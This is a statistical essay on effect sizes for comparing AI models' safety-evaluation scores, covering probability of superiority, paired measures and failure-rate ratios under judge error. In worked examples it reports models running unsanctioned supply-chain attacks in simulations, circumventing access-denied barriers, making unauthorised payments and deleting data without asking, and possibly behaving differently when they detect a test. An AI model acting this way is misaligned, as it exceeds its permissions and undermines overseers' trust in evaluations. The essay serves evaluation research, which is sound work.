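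Probability of superiority (PS) suits scores from language-model judges because it depends only on the order of the scores, and nobody knows whether the step from 3 to 4 is as big as the step from 8 to 9. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) had two judges rate how informative several models' answers were, from 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave two of the models averages of 8.1 and 7.6, while Claude Opus 4.7, with the same instructions, gave them 8.13 and 6.03. The paper describes the judges as strongly consistent, yet the gap is about four times as large with the second judge. PS would be the same for both judges if the second merely stretched the lower part of the scale, but it would differ if they disagreed about which responses were better. Which of these happened can't be determined from the averages alone.

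Cliff's delta can change if the rescaling merges different scores. In GRADED, where A averages 55 and B averages 45, the recorded Cliff's delta is 0.22. If the evaluator turned every score above 50 into a flag and the rest into passes, the failure rates would be 58% for A and 42% for B. Delta would fall to 0.16, because many pairs in which one score was higher would become ties.

With yes/no flags, Cliff's delta turns out to be a familiar number. In FLAGGED, where the true failure rates are 20% and 10%, a random pair of responses has four possible outcomes:

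- only A's response is harmful: 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18
- only B's response is harmful: 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08
- both are harmful: 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02
- neither is harmful: 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

Delta is 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10, the difference between the failure rates. Demler and Demler prove that PS is (1 + the difference)/2 for any pair of rates, which gives 0.55 here.

Nearly three-quarters of the pairs in FLAGGED are ties, so the treatment of ties matters a great deal. Some measures discard them. For example, the win ratio, which Demler and Demler describe as common in large heart-disease trials, divides wins by losses. If models A and B have failure rates of 2% and 1%, PS is 0.505, which looks like no difference. Among the pairs that are not tied, however, A's response is the harmful one 67% of the time. Both figures are correct, but a reader who mistakes the second for PS will think the models are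 much further apart than they are.

### Converting between d and PS

When scores follow bell curves, d and PS are interchangeable. Subtract a random score of B's from a random score of A's. The result also follows a bell curve. Its average is the raw difference between the models, and its standard deviation is √(SD_A² + SD_B²), or √2 × SD if the two spreads are equal. PS is the chance that this result is above zero:

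PS = Φ(raw difference / (√2 × SD)) = Φ(d/√2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For the heights, d is 2.00, so d/√2 is 1.41, and 92% of the curve lies below 1.41. The formula for converting PS back to d is d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(PS), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Salgado (2018) provides conversion tables for 500 values of AUC.

Wuensch points out that the conversion needs a d that weights the two variances equally. Ruscio and Gera calculate that, for the heights, the usual pooled d could range from 1.93 to 2.08 depending on the mix of men and women in the sample, while PS stays at 0.92.

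The conversion from d to PS can be inaccurate when scores don't follow bell curves. Ruscio and Gera reanalysed a survey in which 516 people rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to accept an offer of sex from a stranger. The men averaged 3.74, while 82% of the women chose 1. Counting pairs gives a PS of 0.82, and the bell-curve formula gives 0.84, which is close enough for most purposes. The formula is less accurate on FLAGGED. Treating each flag as a score of 0 or 1 gives d = 0.28, which converts to a PS of 0.58. The correct value is 0.55, so the formula overstates the distance from 0.5 by more than half.

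### How noise shrinks PS

Since PS uses only the order of the scores, it is tempting to think that noise can't do it much harm. The conversion formula shows otherwise. Noise multiplies d by √ρ, the square root of the reliability, so

recorded PS = Φ(√ρ × true d / √2) = Φ(√ρ × Φ⁻¹(true PS))

In GRADED, the true d of 0.50 gives a true PS of Φ(0.354) = 0.638. With ρ = 0.64, the recorded PS is Φ(0.8 × 0.354) = Φ(0.283) = 0.611. Cliff's delta falls from 0.28 to 0.22, about the same proportional drop as in d. Running each scenario four times and averaging the scores would raise the recorded PS to 0.63.

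The loss comes from pairs whose order is reversed by noise. Suppose a response from A has a true score of 52 and a response from B has a true score of 48. If the noise in each recorded score has a standard deviation of 15, the noise in the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 21, and B's response gets the higher recorded score 43% of the time. If the true scores were 70 and 30, this would happen only 3% of the time. Noise reverses pairs in both directions, but A starts with more wins than B, so it has more wins that noise can reverse. Using ranks removes the dependence on the judge's units, but it doesn't protect against noise, because the ranks come from noisy scores.

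Wang and Feng (2023), in *A Flexible Method for Diagnostic Accuracy with Biomarker Measurement Error*, credit the formula to Faraggi, who derived it for medical tests. In their example, the reliability is 0.5, meaning the noise varies as much as the true values, and a recorded AUC of 0.75 corresponds to 0.83 for a test without noise. They warn that a laboratory could drop a useful cancer test because its first, cheap version was too noisy to perform well.

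Rosner, Tworoger and Qiu (2015), in *Correcting AUC for Measurement Error*, checked the loss by simulation. Each simulated study had 100 patients and 100 healthy people, and the true AUC was 0.570, 0.638 or 0.760. The middle value happens to be the true PS in GRADED. In the first simulations, the true values and the noise both followed bell curves, with a reliability of 0.67. The recorded AUC was too low by an average of 0.013, 0.025 and 0.042 respectively, which matches the formula to three decimal places.

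They then made the true values log-normal, a skewed distribution with many low values and a few very high ones. This is closer to what a safety evaluation of a well-trained model produces.

| True AUC | Shortfall, bell-shaped values and noise | Shortfall, skewed values, bell-shaped noise | Shortfall, skewed values and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.570 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| 0.638 | 0.025 | 0.049 | 0.053 |
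| 0.760 | 0.042 | 0.104 | 0.111 |

With skewed values, the recorded AUC was about 0.65 when the true AUC was 0.760. The 95% intervals around the recorded AUC contained the true AUC in only 17% of samples with bell-shaped noise and 13% with skewed noise.

Rosner and colleagues set the noise variance to 0.5 in the first simulation and 1 in the second, and used a different kind of noise in the third, so comparing the columns doesn't show that skewed scores make attenuation worse. The 0.104 shortfall is also hard to reproduce, since calculating the recorded AUC from the article's settings gives about 0.72, a shortfall of only 0.04. The simulations are better evidence for the direction of the error, which was toward 0.5 in all nine cases.

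In a real dataset from the same article, correcting for noise raised the AUC modestly, from 0.589 to 0.618. Rosner and colleagues tested whether a urine marker of painkiller use could identify those with abnormal kidney function among 1,209 Swiss women. The marker's reliability was 0.65 in women with the condition and 0.50 in the others. The correction uses the harmonic mean of the two reliabilities, as the formula for d does when two models have unequal reliabilities.

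### Scores with many zeros

Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, argues for replacing d with Cliff's delta when testing language models. The paper presents a protocol for asking a model the same question many times, and its data are counts of the brands that models recommend. These counts can't be negative and are often zero. According to Żatuchin, d can still be calculated from them, but reading it as a standardised difference is misleading because a standard deviation describes such lopsided data poorly.

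The evidence behind the protocol is limited. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on it, the second version of the paper withdraws results that came from synthetic data, and the paper's claims cover only brand recommendations. But the objection to d is arithmetic, so it applies equally to safety scores. Suppose model E scores 0 on 90% of scenarios and 20 on the rest, while model F scores 0 on 98% and 100 on the rest. Both average 2, so the raw difference and d are both zero, even though E misbehaves five times as often. Cliff's delta is 0.08, which at least reflects that E's scores tend to be higher.

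Żatuchin also repeats the conventional labels for Cliff's delta: negligible below 0.147, small up to 0.33, medium up to 0.474 and large above that. These are even less useful for safety than Cohen's labels for d. In FLAGGED, model A produces harmful responses twice as often as model B, but the delta of 0.10 is "negligible". The labels also don't match Cohen's, since the true difference in GRADED is "medium" by its d of 0.50 but "small" by its delta of 0.28.

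### What PS leaves out

PS can't go above 1, and as it gets close to 1, it barely changes even when the gap between two groups grows a lot. Wuensch reproduces a table of hypothetical differences in IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15. A gap of 30 points gives a PS of 0.92, a gap of 40 gives 0.97 and a gap of 50 gives 0.99. Once the scores of two models no longer overlap, PS is 1 whether the gap is 5 points or 50. An evaluator who compares several new models with a very safe old one could therefore get values close to 1 for all of them and be unable to tell which is the most dangerous.

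The ceiling also makes the effect of noise look small. If the true d were 3, the reliability in GRADED would reduce PS only from 0.98 to 0.96, but the share of pairs in which the safer model gets the worse score would more than double, from under 2% to over 4%.

A more serious problem for safety is that PS doesn't measure how much worse the worse score is, because rescaling the scores doesn't change it. In the comparison of E and F, PS is 0.54, so E looks slightly worse. But F's rare failures score 100, the worst possible result, while E's failures score only 20. PS would be the same if F's failures scored 21. Ruscio and Gera count this insensitivity to outliers as an advantage of PS. In psychology it often is, since an extreme score may come from a typing error or a participant who wasn't paying attention. But in a safety evaluation, it may come from the one response that would have helped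 someone build a weapon.

Two models can have a PS of 0.5 even if they behave very differently. If one always scores 50 and the other scores 0 half the time and 100 half the time, each wins half the pairs. Adding more scenarios won't make the Mann–Whitney test detect this difference reliably. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (2025) argues that the test detects only departures of AUC from 0.5, although textbooks often present it as a test for any difference between two sets of scores.

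### Rankings that go in a circle

PS can favor model Y over model X, Z over Y, and X over Z, a cycle that is impossible when comparing averages. According to *Intransitive Dice* (2013), the mathematicians Steinhaus and Trybuła first noticed this in 1959, and it later became famous through sets of dice in which each die beats the next and the last beats the first.

Demler and Demler give an example that fits a judge's scale from 1 to 5. Here it is with three models, where higher is worse:

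| Model | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 on 40% of scenarios, 4 on 60% | 2.8 |
| Y | 2 on 70% of scenarios, 5 on 30% | 2.9 |
| Z | 3 on every scenario | 3.0 |

Y scores higher than X in 58% of pairs, Z scores higher than Y in 70% (whenever Y scores 2), and X scores higher than Z in 60% (whenever X scores 4). By PS, Y is worse than X, Z is worse than Y, and X is worse than Z. More testing would not remove this cycle, because it comes from the shapes of the distributions and not from sampling error.

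Demler and Demler found a real case in a medical trial with 25,371 participants and four treatment groups. Patients in group A tended to outlive those in B, B outlived C, C outlived D, and D outlived A, though all the differences were very small.

Circles can't occur in GRADED or FLAGGED, because comparisons are always consistent when all the scores follow bell curves or all are yes/no flags. In general, a circle of three must include at least one PS of about 0.62 or lower, and it can't include two of 0.71 or higher. This gives only limited reassurance in AI evaluations, because differences between competing models are often small. For example, the recorded PS in GRADED is 0.61.

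*Success-Odds* suggests comparing each model with the pooled scores of all the models instead of with one other model at a time. This always produces a ranking. In the example, Z has a PS of 0.53 against the pool, X has 0.51 and Y has 0.46, so Z is the worst and Y the best. But the ranking depends on which models are in the pool. If the evaluators drop Z, Y ranks as worse than X, although neither model's scores have changed.

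## Comparing models on the same scenarios

Neither d nor the probability of superiority (PS) accounts for the scores being paired, with one from each model on the same scenario. The pairing is informative because a scenario that elicits misbehavior from one model will often elicit it from the other.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended that people who compare language models analyse the difference on each question instead of comparing two overall averages. The average difference is the same either way. It becomes more precise because part of the luck in the choice of questions affects both models equally and cancels out:

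variance of paired difference = variance of unpaired difference − 2 × covariance of true scores / number of scenarios

The covariance is the correlation between the two models' true scores multiplied by both standard deviations. If the correlation in GRADED is 0.7 and there are 200 scenarios, pairing cuts the standard error of the 10-point difference from 2.5 to 1.9. Miller calls this a "free" reduction. For two models with equal spreads and a correlation of 0.5, Miller calculates that pairing lowers the variance by a third, but the formula gives a half.

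Pairing requires each model's result on each scenario, which developers often don't publish. Chandrahas had only the nine models' overall accuracies on MMLU, so that reanalysis had to be unpaired. A paired one might have found more of the gaps significant.

### Measures for paired scores

Every paired measure starts by subtracting B's score from A's on each scenario. The paired standardised difference, d_z, is

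d_z = average difference / standard deviation of the differences

The paired PS is the share of scenarios on which A scores higher, with ties counted as half. For two models, this is the same as a win rate. If the differences are normally distributed, the paired PS is Φ(d_z).

The matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation also partly reflects the size of the differences. The evaluator ranks the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs and usually leaving out scenarios where the models tie. The evaluator then adds up the ranks where A scored higher, subtracts the ranks where B did, and divides the result by the sum of all the ranks. The measure runs from −1 to 1. It generally differs from the rank-biserial correlation for separate groups, despite the shared name.

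Suppose that A scores higher than B by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points on four scenarios and lower by 20 points on a fifth:

| Measure | What it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paired PS | Direction only | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Matched-pairs rank-biserial | Direction and rank of each difference | (10 − 5)/15 = 0.33 |
| d_z | Actual size of each difference | −2/10.1 = −0.20 |

A behaves worse by the first two measures, and B behaves worse by the third. The usual significance tests differ in the same way. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, explains that the sign test uses only the direction of each difference, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the sizes, and the paired t-test uses the average. The study used the sign test because its hypothesis was about direction, and reported the averages separately to show magnitude. Reporting both also makes sense in safety testing,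 where the one scenario with a 20-point difference may matter more than the other four.

### Consistency and size

If A scores exactly 1 point higher than B on every scenario, and each model's scores have a standard deviation of 20 across scenarios, then d is 0.05, a tiny difference. But the differences don't vary, so their standard deviation is zero and d_z is infinite. d measures how far apart the models are relative to how much scores vary across scenarios, while d_z measures how consistently one model scores higher than the other.

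If the two models' scores have equal spreads and a correlation of r, then

d_z = d / √(2 × (1 − r))

d and d_z are equal when r is 0.5, and d_z is larger when r is higher. Lakens illustrates this with ten ratings of each of two films, which average 8.7 and 7.7. If the ratings came from two separate audiences, d would be 1.13 and PS 79%. If the same ten people rated both films, r would be 0.73, d_z would be 1.50 and the paired PS 93%. The 93% assumes that the differences in ratings follow a bell curve. Eight of the ten people preferred the first film and two rated them equally, so a direct count, with each tie counted as half, gives 90%. To have a 95% chance of a significant result, a follow-up study would need 44 people split into two groups, or only 8 people who each rated both films.

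Psychologists disagree about whether d_z counts as an effect size. Lakens cites Dunlap and colleagues' objection that a high correlation makes an effect more noticeable but not larger, so d_z overstates it. Lakens replies that this objection treats separate groups as the natural design, a bias he calls "designism", and that some questions only make sense as comparisons within the same person. Even so, he generally recommends dividing the mean difference by the average of the two standard deviations, which ignores the correlation, and using d_z to plan sample sizes.

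For AI comparisons, the objection seems right to me in one important respect, which is that d_z depends on the correlation between the models' scores. The 10-point gap in GRADED gives a true d_z of 0.35 if the scores are uncorrelated and 1.12 if their correlation is 0.9. Cohen's labels for d therefore don't apply to d_z, and a d_z from one report isn't comparable with a d from another.

### Why noise does more damage to paired measures

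Pairing removes the difficulty that a scenario poses to both models, but it leaves the measurement noise in both scores. In GRADED, with a correlation of 0.7 between true scores, the variance of the true differences is

400 + 400 − 2 × 0.7 × 20 × 20 = 240

The true standard deviation of the differences is therefore 15.5, and the true d_z is 10/15.5 = 0.65. Each model's noise has a variance of 225. The noise in A's score is independent of the noise in B's, so subtracting one score from the other adds the two variances:

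240 + 225 + 225 = 690

The recorded differences have a standard deviation of 26.3, and the recorded d_z is 0.38, which is 41% lower than it would be without noise. The same noise lowers d by only 20%. It lowers the paired PS from 0.74 to 0.65 and the matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation from 0.64 to 0.41.

The √ρ rule still holds, but ρ now has to be the reliability of the differences. When both models have the same spread and the same reliability, this is

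reliability of differences = ρ × (1 − r) / (1 − ρ × r)

where r is the correlation between true scores. It comes to 0.35 in GRADED, although each model's own scores have a reliability of 0.64. The loss gets worse as the models become more alike:

| Correlation of true scores | True d_z | Recorded d_z | Loss | True paired PS | Recorded paired PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.61 |
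| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 31% | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 41% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 1.12 | 0.43 | 61% | 0.87 | 0.67 |

This is a problem for the most common safety comparison, a new model against its predecessor. Two versions of one model probably do worse on the same scenarios, so their scores are likely to be highly correlated. If the new version really is worse on 87% of scenarios, as in the last row, a single noisy run would show it as worse on 67%.

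Averaging repeated runs increases paired effect sizes more than it increases d. Running each GRADED scenario four times and averaging the scores raises d_z from 0.38 to 0.53, but raises d only from 0.40 to 0.47. An 80% chance of a significant result requires about 55 scenarios with one run each, or 28 with four runs each. The second option doubles the total number of runs, so it makes sense mainly when good scenarios are scarce.

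Noise can change which measure is larger. In GRADED, d_z is larger than d with true scores (0.65 against 0.50) but slightly smaller with recorded scores (0.38 against 0.40), because noise lowers the correlation between the models' scores from 0.70 to 0.45.

In one real study, d_z was lower than d. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model trained to interview psychiatric patients with the version without that training. In each of 60 scenarios, a psychiatrist played the same patient in separate conversations with the two models. Other psychiatrists graded the transcripts for clinical skill from 1 to 5 (best). The trained model averaged 3.04 and the original 2.32. For these grades, d was 0.97 and d_z was 0.77.

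Schmidgall and colleagues attribute the gap to how the transcripts were graded. No evaluator scored both transcripts of a pair, so if a strict evaluator graded one and a lenient evaluator the other, their disagreement became part of the measured difference between the models. Because the two scores in a pair don't share this variation between evaluators, their correlation stays low. If both models' scores had the same standard deviation, the two effect sizes would imply a correlation of only about 0.2. Variation between evaluators can't explain the gap by itself, because it also increases the standard deviation used for d.

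Such a low correlation may not be due to noise alone. The trained model typically took 60 turns per interview and the original took 8, so the two may have done poorly with different patients. Each transcript had only one evaluator, so the study can't separate this explanation from noise. Giving both transcripts for a patient to the same evaluator would have cancelled out that person's general strictness, but the first transcript might then have influenced the grade for the second.

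The trained model scored higher on clinical skill in 46 pairs, lower in 11 and the same in 3. That makes the paired PS 0.79, close to the 0.78 that the bell-curve formula gives for d_z = 0.77. The study's own figure of 80.7% leaves out the ties.

### Discordant pairs

For yes/no flags, the informative scenarios are the discordant pairs, in which one model fails and the other doesn't. The failure rates alone don't determine how many there are. In FLAGGED, where A truly fails on 20% of scenarios and B on 10%, 100 scenarios could produce any of these results:

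| How the failures overlap | Only A fails | Only B fails | Both fail | d_z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B fails only where A does | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.002 |
| The failures are unrelated | 18 | 8 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| The models never fail together | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which ignores scenarios where the models agree and checks whether the rest, called discordant pairs, split more unevenly than coin flips would. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that revise themselves, distinguishes the size of a change (wins minus losses) from the discordance (wins plus losses), which determines how hard the change is to detect. The change is 10 points in every row here, while the discordance ranges from 10 to 30.

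Overlap also affects how many scenarios a test needs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against estimating this number by multiplying the sample size from an unpaired formula by 1 − r. For the middle row, the correct paired formula gives 196 scenarios, while this shortcut gives about 97.

Some audits report only the total number of discordant pairs, or "flips". *Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on bias audits of medical AI agents, points out that this total omits direction, since 26 flips could be split 18 to 8 or 13 to 13. Subtracting one count from the other can also hide effects. If model A is worse on half the scenarios and model B is equally worse on the rest, the effects cancel, and in simulations the paired test almost never detected them. Reporting both counts takes no extra work and avoids the first problem, but only a breakdown by type of scenario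 can reveal the second.

Noise creates flips even when the models don't differ. If evaluators run a model twice and it fails every scenario with a probability of 20%, the two results will differ on 32% of scenarios. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore includes a test that compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. Judge errors also create flips. If the judge in FLAGGED makes its errors independently on each response, the 10 and 0 in the first row become about 13 and 5, and d_z falls from 0.33 to 0.20.

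### Hand's paradox

The paired and unpaired versions of PS can point in opposite directions. Here are two models' scores on three scenarios, where higher is worse:

| Scenario | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 |

A scores higher on two of the three scenarios, so the paired PS is 0.67 and A looks worse. In the unpaired comparison, A's 3 is higher than one of B's scores, its 6 is higher than two, and its 1 is higher than none. A is therefore higher in three of nine comparisons, so the unpaired PS is 0.33 and B looks worse. A thousand scenarios with the same pattern would give the same two values, so the disagreement is not due to noise.

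Statisticians call this Hand's paradox, after David Hand, who wrote about comparing two treatments in 1992. Medical researchers usually can't check for it directly because a patient in an ordinary trial receives only one of the treatments. *Who's Winning?* (2026) explains that the data therefore generally can't show how often the same patient would do better on one treatment than on the other. AI evaluators can give both models the same scenario and calculate both versions.

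*Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2026) notes that the two versions are guaranteed to agree only under strong assumptions, such as a treatment that changes every patient's outcome by the same amount. They also agree in GRADED if the paired scores follow a joint bell curve, since both are then above 0.5 whenever A has the higher average. The paradox can occur only with a more lopsided pattern. A developer could easily produce one by fixing one serious weakness in a new model while making it slightly worse everywhere else.

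In that case, the paired PS would show that the new model is worse on most scenarios, which is useful for finding regressions. It would be a poor way to decide which model to release, because it gives the 7-point improvement on scenario 3 no more weight than a 1-point decline. The unpaired PS happens to favour the new model here, but it doesn't reflect the size of that improvement either. The averages do, at 3.3 for A and 5.0 for B.

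## Differences in failure rates

Many safety evaluations record only whether a model failed, so evaluators compare two models by their failure rates. There are four common ways to do this. In FLAGGED, model A truly fails on 20% of scenarios and model B on 10%, which gives a risk difference of 10 percentage points, a risk ratio of 2.0, an odds ratio of 2.25 and a Cohen's h of 0.28.

### Four ways to compare two rates

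The risk difference is one failure rate minus the other. Here it is 10 percentage points, meaning that A fails in 10 more scenarios per hundred than B. The risk ratio is one rate divided by the other, here 2.0, so A fails twice as often as B.

The odds ratio is one model's odds of failure divided by the other's, where the odds are p/(1 − p) for a failure rate p. Model A fails once for every four times it doesn't fail, so its odds are 0.25. Model B's odds are about 0.11, so the odds ratio is 2.25.

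Cohen's h first turns each rate into an angle, in radians:

h = 2 × arcsin(√p_A) − 2 × arcsin(√p_B)

In FLAGGED, the difference between the angles, h, is 0.93 − 0.64 ≈ 0.28. The rates are converted to angles because chance affects some rates more than others. With 200 scenarios, a recorded rate near 50% typically differs from the true rate by about 3.5 percentage points, and one near 1% by about 0.7. After the conversion, the typical error is nearly the same everywhere except very close to 0% and 100%, so if two pairs of models have the same h, the models in each pair are about equally easy to tell apart.

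The four measures can rank the same pairs of models quite differently:

| Failure rates | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 10 points | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| 20% and 10% | 10 points | 2.0 | 2.25 | 0.28 |
| 11% and 1% | 10 points | 11 | 12.2 | 0.48 |
| 2% and 1% | 1 point | 2.0 | 2.02 | 0.08 |

A ratio of failure rates should be reported with at least one of the rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, sums up one honesty test by stating that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed 10 times as often as Astra. That could mean 50% against 5%, or 0.1% against 0.01%.

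The risk ratio also depends on whether the evaluator counts failures or successes. OpenAI reports that resistance to attacks that hide instructions for the model in a web page or document rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. The ratio of the success rates is 1.04, which looks like almost no change, but the failure rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The odds ratio is about 18.6 whether failures or successes are counted (or 1/18.6 if the models are compared in the opposite order). This symmetry is a good reason to use odds ratios. Another is that logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes/no outcomes, produces them automatically.

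The drawback of the odds ratio is that people read it as a risk ratio. This matters little when failures are rare, because the two ratios are nearly equal, but it matters a lot when failures are common. In another of OpenAI's tests, Sol tried to get around a barrier such as an access-denied error in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. The risk ratio is 3.4, but the odds ratio is 7.6.

h is hard to interpret by itself because it is a difference between angles, so it is mainly useful for planning. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, each model must be tested on a separate set of about 2 × (2.8/h)² scenarios, which comes to 195 in FLAGGED. Cohen gave h the same labels and thresholds as d, and they are no more useful for h. A model that fails on 2% of scenarios instead of 1% has an h of 0.08, far below the threshold for "small", although it does twice as much harm.

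### A published comparison

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Astra before its release and compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5. In simulated cybersecurity tests, AISI counted how often each model took an unrequested harmful action against targets outside the test. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing real was at risk, and the evaluators had switched off the classifiers that would normally block such activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra, 6.3% for Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

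| Measure | Astra (29.2%) and Sol (6.3%) | Astra (29.2%) and GPT-5.5 (0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 22.9 points | 29.2 points |
| Risk ratio | 4.6 | undefined |
| Odds ratio | 6.1 | undefined |
| Cohen's h | 0.63 | 1.14 |

Astra took the action in about 23 more runs per hundred than Sol, or 4.6 times as often. The odds ratio is about six, which could be misread as "six times as often". The difference is "medium" by Cohen's labels. The title of Constantin's (2026) news report, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, gives only Astra's own rate. That rate is alarming, but it doesn't show whether Astra is any worse than earlier models.

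Neither ratio can be calculated because GPT-5.5 had no failures. A common fix is to add half a failure to each model's count, but the result then depends mostly on the number of runs. If one model fails in 29 of 100 runs and the other in none, the adjusted risk ratio is 29.5/0.5 = 59. If they fail in 290 and 0 of 1,000 runs, it is 581. The risk difference is 29 percentage points in both cases.

According to Help Net Security, AISI's main reservation is that the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. This could distort individual failure rates, and also the comparison between models if one detects such signs more often than another or responds to them differently.

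OpenAI's system card reports an earlier count from AISI's test, in which Astra took out-of-scope actions in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% is well below 29.2%, so the two figures must come from different runs or different counting rules, and comparing the 12% with Sol's 6.3% would be a mistake.

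The counts of 60 and 2 can be compared, and they show how imprecise a ratio becomes when one count is tiny. The clearer instructions lowered the failure rate by 11.6 points, with a 95% interval from about 9 to 15. The risk ratio is 30, but its interval runs from about 7 to more than 120. One more failure under the clearer instructions would have cut the ratio to 20 but barely changed the difference.

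### From the test to ordinary use

Evaluators choose scenarios that are likely to provoke failures, so a failure rate in a test is usually much higher than the rate in ordinary use. OpenAI repeatedly warns of this. The risk difference therefore can't be applied directly to ordinary use, because a model with 10 extra failures per hundred hostile scenarios won't have 10 extra per hundred everyday conversations. A risk ratio is more likely to carry over, because it stays the same if failure is a hundred times rarer in ordinary use for both models.

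But that condition often fails. OpenAI placed models in simulated offices, gave them tasks such as handling email and making purchases, and counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised payments. Sol's rate was 18.8% and Astra's was 3.4%. When OpenAI added a written policy on when to ask the user for approval, which users get by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. The risk difference fell from 15.4 percentage points to 5.0, and the risk ratio fell from 5.5 to 2.7. The policy reduced Sol's rate far more than Astra's, so neither the risk difference nor the risk ratio from the first test would have predicted its value in the second.

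The direction of the difference can also change between tests. Sol failed more often than Astra in the office test, the access-barrier test and the hidden-instruction test, but less often in AISI's test. Which model is "safer" overall depends on which of these situations matter most.

### How a judge's errors change the measures

The judge's errors bias these figures, but a model's run-to-run variation doesn't bias them much, because even one run per scenario gives the right failure rate on average.

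Suppose that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both models. Recorded failures are then the harmful responses it catches plus the harmless ones it wrongly flags:

recorded rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

recorded rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

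The term 1 − specificity is the rate that a perfectly safe model would get. It is the same for both models, so it disappears when one recorded rate is subtracted from the other:

recorded difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

The judge in FLAGGED has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, so the factor is 0.85. Model A's recorded rate is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 22%, and model B's is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 13.5%. The last column of the table shows how much of the distance from "no difference" is lost.

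| Measure | True | Recorded | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 10 points | 8.5 points | 15% |
| Risk ratio | 2.0 | 1.63 | 37% |
| Odds ratio | 2.25 | 1.81 | 35% |
| Cohen's h | 0.28 | 0.22 | 21% |

Cliff's delta for flags equals the risk difference, so it also falls by 15%. The smaller h raises the number of scenarios needed per model from 195 to 313.

The risk ratio is distorted most because false alarms add about the same amount to both rates, which brings their ratio closer to 1. Missed failures don't affect it. If the judge caught only 90% of harmful responses but raised no false alarms, the recorded rates would be 18% and 9%, and the ratio would still be 2.0. With no missed failures and the same 5% of false alarms, the rates would be 24% and 14.5%, and the ratio would be 1.66. Specificity therefore matters more than sensitivity to an evaluator who plans to report a ratio.

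If the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, it flags harmful and harmless responses at the same rate, and the recorded difference is zero. If they add up to less than 1, the judge flags harmless responses at a higher rate than harmful ones, and the difference changes sign. The formula for the recorded difference doesn't hold if there is differential error, meaning that the judge's sensitivity or specificity differs between the models.

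### Rare failures

The failures that worry people most are usually rare, and false alarms do the most damage there. Suppose that model A truly fails on 1% of scenarios and model B on 0.1%, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, which is better than the judge in FLAGGED. Out of 10,000 responses from each model:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 100 | 10 |
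| Harmful and flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Harmless but flagged | 99 | 100 |
| All flags | 189 | 109 |

The true risk ratio is 10, but the recorded ratio is 1.7 because more than half of A's flags and more than nine in ten of B's are false alarms. The risk difference changes less, falling from 0.90 to 0.80 percentage points, which is 89% of its true size. But most readers would consider a difference of less than one point negligible even if it were accurate, so reporting only the risk difference would obscure the tenfold difference in behaviour.

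The risk difference also becomes harder to detect, even though it hardly shrinks. The number of false alarms varies by chance between tests, and this variation can obscure the few real failures. Cohen's h falls from 0.14 to 0.07, which raises the number of scenarios needed per model from about 830 to about 3,500.

Specificity has to be extremely high before the ratio is even roughly right:

| Specificity | Recorded risk ratio (true ratio 10) |
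|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.7 |
| 0.999 | 5.3 |
| 0.9999 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 10 |

OpenAI reports a comparison with even rarer failures. It had both Sol and Astra redo the final turn of 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. An automated monitor graded the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. A grade of 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

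| Flags | Sol | Astra | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% | 5.8 points | 1.4 |
| Severity 3 or higher | 0.135% (73 tasks) | 0.063% (34 tasks) | 0.07 points | 2.1 |

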